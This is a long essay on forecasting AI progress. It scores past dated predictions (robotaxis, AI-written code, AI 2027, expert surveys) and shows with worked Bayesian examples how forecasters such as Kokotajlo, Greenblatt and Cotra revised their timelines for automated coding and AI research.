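She should also use the median of the ratios, not the average. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that a milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month, provided it has not arrived already. Half of such milestones arrive before the forecaster's median date, so the median ratio is 1. But a few arrive very late, which makes the average wait 1.44 times the median ($1/\ln 2$), so the average ratio would make even this perfect forecaster look 44% too optimistic.

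Short forecasts need extra care because a small delay greatly changes the ratio between the predicted and actual wait. A three-month delay doubles the wait in a three-month forecast but adds only 8% to the wait in a three-year one.

### Thirteen dated predictions

The table lists predictions that looked no more than three years ahead. Three come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of public statements with verdicts on those that have come due. Four are median forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI analysed with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organiser, the AI Digest. Kokotajlo's prediction comes from a 2021 essay discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Elon Musk made his robotaxi prediction at a Tesla event for investors.

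Many forecasters predict what level a measure will reach by a fixed date, rather than when it will reach a given level. Their forecasts can still be used to estimate a rough ratio if growth was steady. The combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about \$6.4 billion to \$30.4 billion during 2025. The survey had predicted \$16 billion for December. At a constant growth rate, revenue would have passed that level after about seven months instead of twelve, which gives a ratio of 0.6.

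| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | A small service began in June 2025 | Over 3.5 |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 | About 0.4 |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Taylor's verdict is "mostly false" | Over 1 |
| Survey, end of 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40.7% | 1.0 |
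| Survey, end of 2024 | 62% on Cybench (security competitions) | End of 2025 | 82% | About 0.6 |
| Survey, end of 2024 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | End of 2025 | 80.9% | Over 1 |
| Survey, end of 2024 | Three companies' revenue at \$16 billion a year | End of 2025 | \$30.4 billion | About 0.6 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code in October | 2 or more |
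| AI 2027, April 2025 | Leading company worth \$500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 2 to 3 |
| A commentator on X, 2025 | 75% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | End of 2025 | 37.2% | Over 1 |
| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | AI works alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February | Under 1 at 50% success |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI announced it on 6 September | About 1 |
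| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Not settled |

Six of these milestones arrived later than predicted, four arrived earlier and two were about on time, though a different selection would give a different balance. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, nine overestimated AI and only one underestimated it. Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress, so the collection can't show how accurate a typical forecaster is.

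Grading predictions as true or false also hides how far off they were. One writer predicted at the end of 2024 that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of graphics memory by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor graded this as false but close, because a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored about as well as o3 but came out in the fourth quarter. The actual wait was no more than about 1.3 times the predicted one. Someone else predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. That was also false, and nothing close to it has happened.

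Schrittwieser didn't specify a success rate for his prediction, so it could count as early or late. At 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6 probably met it four months before his deadline, though the wide error range on its estimate extends below eight hours. At 80% success, the best horizon that METR had published by May was a little over three hours.

### Who decides that a milestone has arrived

In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei expects AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and says it may write essentially all code within twelve. He doesn't specify whose code or how to count it. When Fortune (2025) reported the remarks on 13 March 2025, it replaced "may" with "will" in a picture caption, so a grader who relied on the caption would test a stronger claim than Amodei made.

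Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) tests the most generous reading of Amodei's 90% prediction, that it covered only Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the prediction, AI was writing about 90% of the code merged into shared codebases on some Anthropic teams, but about half across the company. AI's company-wide share would be closer to 90% if the count included every useful script, even those that staff ran only once.

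Amodei's forecast of three to six months suggests a median of about four and a half. The post's author thought the real wait would be 9 to 15 months, or 2 to 3.3 times that median. He had expected Amodei to be wrong, and estimated that he would have won a little over one bit of credit from him, meaning that his own forecast would have given the actual outcome a little over twice the probability that Amodei's did.

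It is unclear when the milestone arrived, because later figures conflict. In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic itself reported only that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. If the true share was still below 90% then, the ratio is over 3.

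OpenAI seems to have done much better with its target of building an AI research intern. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that target in October 2025, along with a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes him as preferring such goals to arguing over what counts as AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

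That definition doesn't require the system to succeed at any particular rate or to work alone. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents still needed a lot of human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. Someone who expected an intern to finish multi-day work reliably could reasonably conclude that the milestone hasn't been reached. OpenAI also chose the target, worked towards it and judged the result, so its report of meeting the target on time is weaker evidence than an outsider's correct forecast would be.

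### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

The AI 2027 scenario is useful for scoring because it made many numerical predictions about 2025. In February 2026, its writers graded 15 of them, estimating for each how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning the same speed.

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, the graders combined the scores within each category before combining the categories. This put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on whether they used means or medians. When they weighted each prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. At 58% to 84% of the predicted pace, a milestone forecast to be one year away would take 14 to 21 months to arrive.

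Coding scores were the clearest shortfall. In the scenario, the top SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about \$20 billion a year instead of \$18 billion.

The score for time horizons depended on which version of the forecast the graders used. Horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central AI 2027 trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, which is almost exactly on schedule. But the graph the group originally published contained an error, and horizons were growing at only 0.66 times the pace it showed. A reader who had planned around that graph would have needed to allow about 50% more time for each milestone.

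AI's effect on the speed of software research scored only 17%, for a different reason. In a comment on a Second Thoughts article, one of the graders explains that the score is low mostly because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, after METR's trial found that AI tools slowed developers down. By the end of the year, the estimate had only reached the level that the scenario had assumed at the start. In a reply to a reader, the project accepts that this arguably makes the grading too harsh. The low score shows that AI was helping less than the scenario assumed, but it isn't good evidence that AI's help was growing slowly.

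The scenario's qualitative predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. The graders thought it correctly predicted that AI agents would become useful to programmers while general-purpose assistants struggled to find users. But it overestimated the leading company's lead, predicting three to nine months, while the graders put the real lead among the top American companies at no more than two months.

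In August 2026, the project graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in what it graded. The project dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a large miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also began to score AI's help inside companies separately from the help available to the public. The rise from 65% to about 80% is therefore not a reliable measure of acceleration.

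Some of the scenario's predictions for mid-2026 also failed. In the scenario, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together by then, but this had not happened. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of how many Americans would name AI as an important problem. The survey the project had chosen to measure this showed no increase.

Even an accurate score for 2025 wouldn't show that the scenario will stay on schedule, because its predicted trend steepens. The central trajectory, which horizons were matching, has the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In May, METR's figure was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one about every six weeks. The scenario's early and late parts therefore need separate grades, and the forecaster's decision depends on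 the late part.

### What the surveys and panels got right

The 421 survey respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, their predictions were close on most benchmarks. Besides the three benchmarks in the table, they made predictions for RE-Bench and OSWorld. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they predicted 60% and the best score was 72.6%.

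People who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but their predictions were about as accurate as everyone else's. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily have been chance. One year of benchmark results therefore isn't enough to decide which group has the better long-range view. Someone may expect fast progress on tests and still think that tests are a poor guide to real work.

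The respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of that error came from an outdated figure in the question, which gave combined revenue as \$4.7 billion when it was about \$6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But respondents also underestimated growth. They often assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure gives \$19.2 billion, still far below the actual \$30.4 billion.

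The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a larger contest from 2022, whose 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's short-range questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. The questions covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so this is only weak evidence about AI experts.

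The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panels have underestimated AI performance on benchmarks. In late 2025, the institute asked panelists about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and the median expert expected the best accuracy in 2026 to be 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark performance outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

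Something similar happened with time horizons in the spring of 2026. When the next survey opened on 20 April, the longest published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's old long-run trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives that result as 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeds the public's forecast and almost reaches the other two. The chart that Naam reproduces puts the same model at four hours, which would exceed all three.

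The same panelists also estimated when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, which at seven months each would take until early 2027. The experts therefore expected either a sharp slowdown or trouble with the measurements. If the trend continues and METR can measure horizons that long, the experts' forecast will have been years too late.

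These results are evidence against dismissing fast benchmark gains as hype. But they give a forecaster who was already using a four-month doubling time no reason to change her date, because she had assumed the trend that surprised the panelists.

### Whether real-world use arrives later

People who follow AI often expect benchmark scores to arrive early and practical benefits late. Epoch AI quotes a version of this view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

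In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, but Astral Codex Ten reports that this did not happen. AI systems reached the predicted scores on Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro early, while Tesla's robotaxis arrived years late.

Revenue was an exception, growing almost twice as much as the survey predicted and slightly faster than AI 2027 predicted. Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, the opposite of the usual pattern. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam also rose more slowly than the people in the table expected. According to Lee, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 44.7% by April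 2026, below the 75% that the commentator had predicted for the previous December.

Milestones that require AI to replace people have mostly arrived later than predicted, even when revenue milestones arrived early. This record makes more sense if we separate AI that helps people from AI that replaces them. Customers will pay for a coding assistant that fails often, as long as a person can catch the failures, so its use can spread as soon as it saves more time than it wastes. A driverless robotaxi can't depend on someone to correct it, and an AI that replaces an office worker has to handle the rare and awkward parts of the job as well as the common ones.

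The automated coder is a replacement milestone because it has to replace a company's human software engineers entirely. AI can write a high share of a company's code and still fall well short of that. Redwood Research guesses that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of about twentyfold for the automated coder.

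Still, the robotaxi record is probably too pessimistic for coding. AI companies can use a new model on their own code without asking a regulator, and automatic tests catch many mistakes before they do any harm. The companies also have a strong incentive, since faster coding helps them build the next model. Amodei's forecast about code is a closer match, but it covered only a few months, which exaggerates its ratio. The two gradings of AI 2027 cover longer periods and a wider mix of measures, and their headline paces of 65% to 90% give ratios between 1.1 and 1.5. That range is a reasonable starting point for a one-year forecast of the automated coder, and it gives a wait of 13 to 18 months.

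A forecaster shouldn't apply the correction to a date that already includes it. The AI Futures Project calculated in April that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August that it would arrive in mid-2027 at 75%. Both dates already reflect the slower pace, so multiplying the wait by another 1.5 would count the same delay twice.

### How long-range dates have moved

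We can't yet score forecasts for the 2040s, but we can see how much forecasters change them. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, their combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2061. That date had barely changed by 2022, when it was 2060, but in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047.

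That jump shortened the expected wait by about a third, from the 37 years that would have remained to 24. Going from three years to one would shorten the wait by two thirds, a proportionally larger change than thousands of researchers made after one of the biggest surprises in the field's history. Large revisions can still be right, and a short wait can shrink by a large fraction after modest progress. But by this comparison, it would be unusual for a single year of results to justify cutting a three-year forecast to one year.

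Predicted dates also move later. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system moved roughly two decades earlier during 2022 and 2023, to the early 2030s. Since then it has moved both later and earlier by a year or more. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A forecaster who reacted fully to each swing would often have had to reverse her earlier changes.

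The institute's panel revised its views less sharply. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked participants to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Despite nine months of fast progress, about three quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

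Older predictions are a reason to be wary of confident dates from experts. In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions much like old ones that had already failed.

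A forecaster working in 2026 can track capability on the same scale for several years, and her milestone has a more precise test than "human-level AI". Most of those people lacked these advantages, so their failures don't give her a ratio to apply to her own forecast. They still show that a predicted date can stay the same distance away for decades, and that expertise doesn't replace a record of dated predictions that others can check.

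### Where the record misleads

The forecasts that matter most here haven't come due. Anthropic expected powerful AI, roughly as capable as Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that about a 6% chance under a more precise definition. OpenAI's automated researcher isn't due until March 2028. The predictions with known results are mostly about benchmark scores and company finances, which are poor substitutes for either event.

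Grading recent predictions only by the milestones that have already arrived biases the result toward early arrivals. Suppose ten forecasts from late 2024 each had a three-year median, and four of the milestones have arrived by late 2026. Those four took at most two years, so their ratios of actual to predicted time are all below about 0.7. Averaging only those four would make the forecasters look far too cautious, even if the other six milestones end up taking a decade. Grading all ten together, with the other six recorded as "at least 0.7" until they arrive, avoids this bias.

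Vague predictions rarely count against the people who make them. In 2025, Musk predicted digital superintelligence that year or else "next year for sure". He defined it as AI smarter than any human at anything, so people could argue long after the deadline about whether it had arrived. Predictions with a good test are easier to settle. In 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen expected AI to match top human forecasters within one or two years, while Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, expected it to take 10 to 15. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* measures the gap, reporting an average error of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, where lower is better.

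Readers also remember a striking failure, such as the prediction of a million robotaxis, more easily than a dull success, such as the survey that predicted 40% on FrontierMath when the actual result was 40.7%. Sceptics' correct predictions tend to be less memorable too. Gary Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded him correct. A forecaster can avoid this bias by scoring every prediction in a set fixed in advance, such as those in the survey and AI 2027.

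If AI progress has accelerated, the old ratios will be too pessimistic for forecasts that don't include the acceleration. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in one year at the old rate, and similar milestones have taken 1.5 times as long as forecast. She should then expect the milestone to take 18 months at the old rate. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and stays that fast, it will take about nine and a half months. But if she already assumed the faster rate when she forecast one year, the same ratio gives 18 months.

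## Revising the forecast

The calculations so far give several dates for the same milestone, ranging from about one to about three years away. To combine them into a single forecast, the forecaster has to decide how much she believes each one. To use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities when evidence arrives, she has to give each date a probability.

She first writes down her old forecast as a full spread of dates, with the rate of progress, the required time horizon and the amount of AI assistance that it assumed. Next, she lists the hypotheses that could explain the recent results and gives each its own spread of dates. She then judges how probable the results were under each hypothesis. Dividing one of these probabilities by another gives a likelihood ratio, and

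$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Finally, she weights the spreads by their new probabilities, adds them, and reports both the median and the chance of arrival within a year.

### A calculation with two hypotheses

Suppose the median time to the milestone is three years under "steady" and one year under "fast", and under each, the monthly chance of reaching it stays constant until it is reached. The chance of reaching it within a year is then 21% under "steady" and 50% under "fast". The forecaster starts with a 20% chance of "fast", or odds of 1 to 4, and judges the recent results six times as probable under "fast" as under "steady". Her new odds are 6 to 4, or a 60% chance.

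The chance of arrival within a year is now $0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 21\%$, or 38%. Her median is the time $t$ in years at which half the probability remains:

$$0.6 \times 2^{-t} + 0.4 \times 2^{-t/3} = 0.5$$

The solution is $t \approx 1.48$, so her median is about 18 months. That is half a year later than the "fast" median, even though she thinks "fast" is more likely than not. If she used only the more likely hypothesis for her forecast, she would overstate the chance of arrival within a year by 12 percentage points.

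| Old chance of "fast" | Likelihood ratio | New chance of "fast" | Median in months | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18% | 29 | 26% |
| 10% | 6 | 40% | 22 | 32% |
| 10% | 20 | 69% | 16 | 41% |
| 20% | 2 | 33% | 24 | 30% |
| 20% | 6 | 60% | 18 | 38% |
| 20% | 20 | 83% | 14 | 45% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 16 | 40% |
| 50% | 6 | 86% | 14 | 46% |
| 50% | 20 | 95% | 13 | 49% |

No row has a median as short as 12 months, because "fast" gives exactly a 50% chance within a year and any weight on "steady" lowers the total. Getting the median to within about a month of one year requires 90% confidence in "fast". Starting from 20%, that would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36.

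She could also reach a one-year median by adding an even faster hypothesis. If "very fast" has a six-month median, it gives a 75% chance of arrival within a year, and she has to give it about 1.2 times the weight of "steady", for example 25% on "steady", 46% on "fast" and 29% on "very fast". Someone who announces a one-year median has therefore either ruled out the slow case almost completely or given serious weight to arrival within months.

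The revised forecast also depends on whether her published three-year median already included the 20% chance of "fast". Combining a three-year median for "steady" with a 20% chance of "fast" gives a median of 29 months before the evidence. If her published median already included that 20%, her "steady" median must have been about four years, and the same evidence then gives a combined median of 19 months and a 36% chance within a year.

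When each scenario covers a narrower range of dates, the median shifts more as the scenarios' probabilities change. Suppose "fast" means arrival between 6 and 18 months from now, and "steady" means between two and four years, with every date in each range equally likely. Raising the chance of "fast" from 40% to 60% moves the median from 28 months to 16, while the chance of arrival within a year rises only from 20% to 30%. A headline about the median would make that revision sound much larger than it was.

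### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

The ratio of 6 was an assumption. The forecaster can estimate a ratio from real evidence by calculating how probable METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic would be at different true rates. The table shows the results, first with METR's informal range of 1.3 to 3 treated as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, then with errors twice as large. The values are scaled so that the best-fitting hypothesis has a value of 1.

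| True rate (old rate = 1) | Wait in months | Relative likelihood | With doubled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as before | 36 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 1.9, and constant | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, and constant | 12 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 1.9, and rising fast enough for a one-year wait | 12 | 1 | 1 |

How far she revises her forecast should depend on both the measurement and how much she trusts it. The likelihood ratio between a tripled rate and the old one is about 9 with the smaller errors but less than 2 when those errors are doubled. Doubling them is reasonable if her milestone depends on messy work or on every company, because METR measured well-specified tasks at one company.

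METR's figure is equally consistent with a rate that stays at 1.9 and one that starts at 1.9 and rises. It is good evidence against the old rate, but it doesn't show whether she should expect the milestone in 19 months or in 12. Her choice between those depends on what she already believed about AI speeding up its own development. A second measurement could distinguish the two, because a rising rate would reach about 2.9 after six months.

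She should also consider how likely METR was to publish such a figure if little had changed. METR doesn't take money from AI companies, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the assessment's co-authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives a similar offer to step aside. I would lower the likelihood ratio only slightly for this, and more for the redactions, which stop anyone else from checking the most informative evidence.

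### Counting the same evidence twice

The ECI, the AECI and the time horizon can all rise because of the same few models. A forecaster who assigns each rise a likelihood ratio of 6 and multiplies the ratios gets 216, which raises the probability of "fast" from 20% to 98% and gives a median of 12 months. That calculation is right only if the three measures have independent errors.

If $n$ equally noisy measures agree, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, they are worth

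$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three measures and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.15. The combined likelihood ratio is $6^{1.15}$, or about 8, and the chance of "fast" rises to 66%. The median is then between 16 and 17 months. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but the models and many of the skills under test overlap, so it is probably high.

Agreement between forecasting methods can mislead in the same way. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, so the agreement is somewhat informative. But the same person chose all the inputs, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices. Similarly, the opinions of forecasters who all read METR's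 report are not separate measurements.

News that the forecaster already expected has a likelihood ratio near 1. Before METR published its estimate of 1.9, Anthropic had put its own speed-up at 1.7. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish says Anthropic began the process with METR "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". A forecaster who had accepted the company's figures should have revised her forecast only for the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 and for the independent confirmation, while one who had dismissed them should have revised hers more.

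### Why future revisions should average zero

If a forecaster expects next month's news to raise her probability, she should raise it now. Suppose an unusually strong set of results has a 60% chance of appearing in the next quarter under "fast" and a 10% chance under "steady". If she puts 20% on "fast" and 80% on "steady", the chance of such results is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 20%.

| Next quarter | Chance | New chance of "fast" | New median in months |
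|---|---|---|---|
| Strong results | 20% | 60% | 18 |
| Ordinary results | 80% | 10% | 32 |

The average of her possible new probabilities is $0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 10\%$, which equals the 20% she started with, so she can't plan to raise her probability after strong results and leave it unchanged after ordinary ones. In this example, ordinary results, which she expects in four quarters out of five, should move her date later by a few months each time, and strong results should move it earlier by almost a year.

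Revisions average zero for the probability of arrival by a fixed date, but not for the median date, which moves later whenever time passes without an arrival. Under "steady", the chance of arrival within three years is 50%, and the chance of arrival in the first year is 21%. If the first year passes without an arrival, the chance of arrival in the remaining two years is 37%. Averaged over both cases, the probability of arrival by the original three-year date is still 50%, but a forecaster who is still waiting after a year has a later median date than before.

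A forecaster should usually become more certain as evidence accumulates. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it expected a year of data to reduce, on average, its uncertainty about when the automated coder would arrive. But if the milestone began to look further away, the uncertainty could grow, because the remaining probability would spread over more years and growth in compute and staff is likely to slow.

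A long run of revisions in one direction is a good reason to look for a mistake, though it doesn't prove there is one. The forecaster may be adjusting too little each time, or leaving out the same consideration. Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts in both directions. While he was working on AI 2027, his median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten. The scenario stayed centred on 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year.

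### Greenblatt and Cotra

Ryan Greenblatt has twice revised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the start of 2029. Because the event and deadline stayed the same, we can work out how strong he took the evidence to be.

At the beginning of 2025 he put the chance at about 25%, and in August, after GPT-5, he cut it to about 15%. Measured progress had sped up. According to Redwood Research, the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024. He lengthened his forecast anyway because he had thought it quite plausible that companies would successfully scale up reinforcement learning and reach eight-hour horizons by then, and the results fell short of that. His revision implies a likelihood ratio of about one half for arrival by the deadline.

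Greenblatt told a reader of his Redwood Research post that he had based the revision mostly on the year as a whole and had used the release of GPT-5 as an occasion to write. The post's title mentions GPT-5, which makes the revision look like a response to one disappointing model.

In April 2026, he raised his estimate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE (software engineering) tasks* (2026) gives just under 30% by the end of 2028, the same deadline as before. A footnote puts full automation at perhaps 26% and a slightly weaker milestone at 30%. On the original definition, he had roughly doubled his odds and returned to his January 2025 estimate, with 15 fewer months to go.

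Greenblatt didn't think one or two models above expectations justified changing a forecast much. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did so again. He also set AI agents to work on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years and whose results software could easily check. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. He had expected AI time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long.

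He was still far from forecasting automation soon, because most AI research isn't like those projects. It needs expensive experiments, or judgement about what to try. On a hard AI research problem, the same setup made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week, mainly because the agents were bad at finding and choosing ideas. He also cautions against double counting, because he had always expected AI research to speed up as AI got better at it, and his forecast already included that general effect.

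In March, Ajeya Cotra revised her forecast of the time horizon itself. In January, she had predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) raises her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

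On a log scale, a bell curve fitted to her January median and upper figure gives about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Either the evidence was extraordinary or her January range was too narrow. The second is more likely, because the evidence was an estimate for one model with a wide margin of error. The new guess itself wasn't extreme, since going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes one doubling every 3.3 months.

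Cotra had another reason to expect a steep rise. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a years-long project can be split into pieces that take weeks. If AI agents can handle 80-hour tasks and keep good enough records, teams of them might manage much larger projects. She doubted this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months, but the possibility made it hard to set an upper limit for the year.

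Yet she kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026. Other forecasters had told her in January that 10% seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again. Automating research also requires judgement and creativity, and a longer horizon on software tasks is weaker evidence about those. Other forecasters can likewise revise their forecasts for the measure and the milestone separately.

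### Kokotajlo and Lifland, from April to August

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's two main changes were to cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four and the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one. At a four-month doubling time, the shorter horizon alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

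The effect of each change depends on whether the doublings speed up. The table starts from Opus 4.6's one-hour 80% horizon and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. It is a simplified reconstruction, not the project's own model.

| First doubling | Required horizon | Wait if doublings stay the same length | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months | 40 months |
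| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months | 29 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months | 27 months |

The last column comes close to Kokotajlo's actual dates. There, the faster doubling time saves 11 months and the lower requirement saves only two, because the lower requirement removes the last doublings, which are the shortest. So most of his revision probably came from the faster measured pace, and six months is the most that the lower requirement could have contributed at a four-month doubling time.

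Opus 4.6 was one of the new models that supported the faster trend, and the AI Futures Project says that Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement because the model impressed him. Doing both counts the same evidence twice if he was impressed by its time horizon, but not if he was impressed by how useful it was in practice at a given horizon. The project also cites the commercial success of Anthropic's coding tool, which had reached annualised revenue of more than \$2.5 billion nine months after its release.

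By August, the project had a method that didn't use a required horizon. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives software engineers (the uplift minus one) keeps doubling at a fixed pace. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. The same calculation gives 33 months if the uplift is only 1.2, near the top of the range that METR had found in a study of developers, and 13 months if it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April. In the project's full model, the doubling time shrinks as automation advances, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's published median was only 15 months away.

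Lifland and Halstead both adjusted the model's output to get their own forecasts. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same for a similar milestone in the AI 2027 forecast, choosing 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, and the chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The result of the Bayesian calculation needs the same kind of correction, because every hypothesis on the forecaster's list could be wrong.

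### Reactions to METR's November report

The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland moved his median for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, who in August had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, also now expected it in 2027. They and their colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

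Lifland and colleagues were badly surprised, because in August even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. To update, they again ran the model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the runs that met both conditions were accelerating less sharply than the typical run that matched only the November figure.

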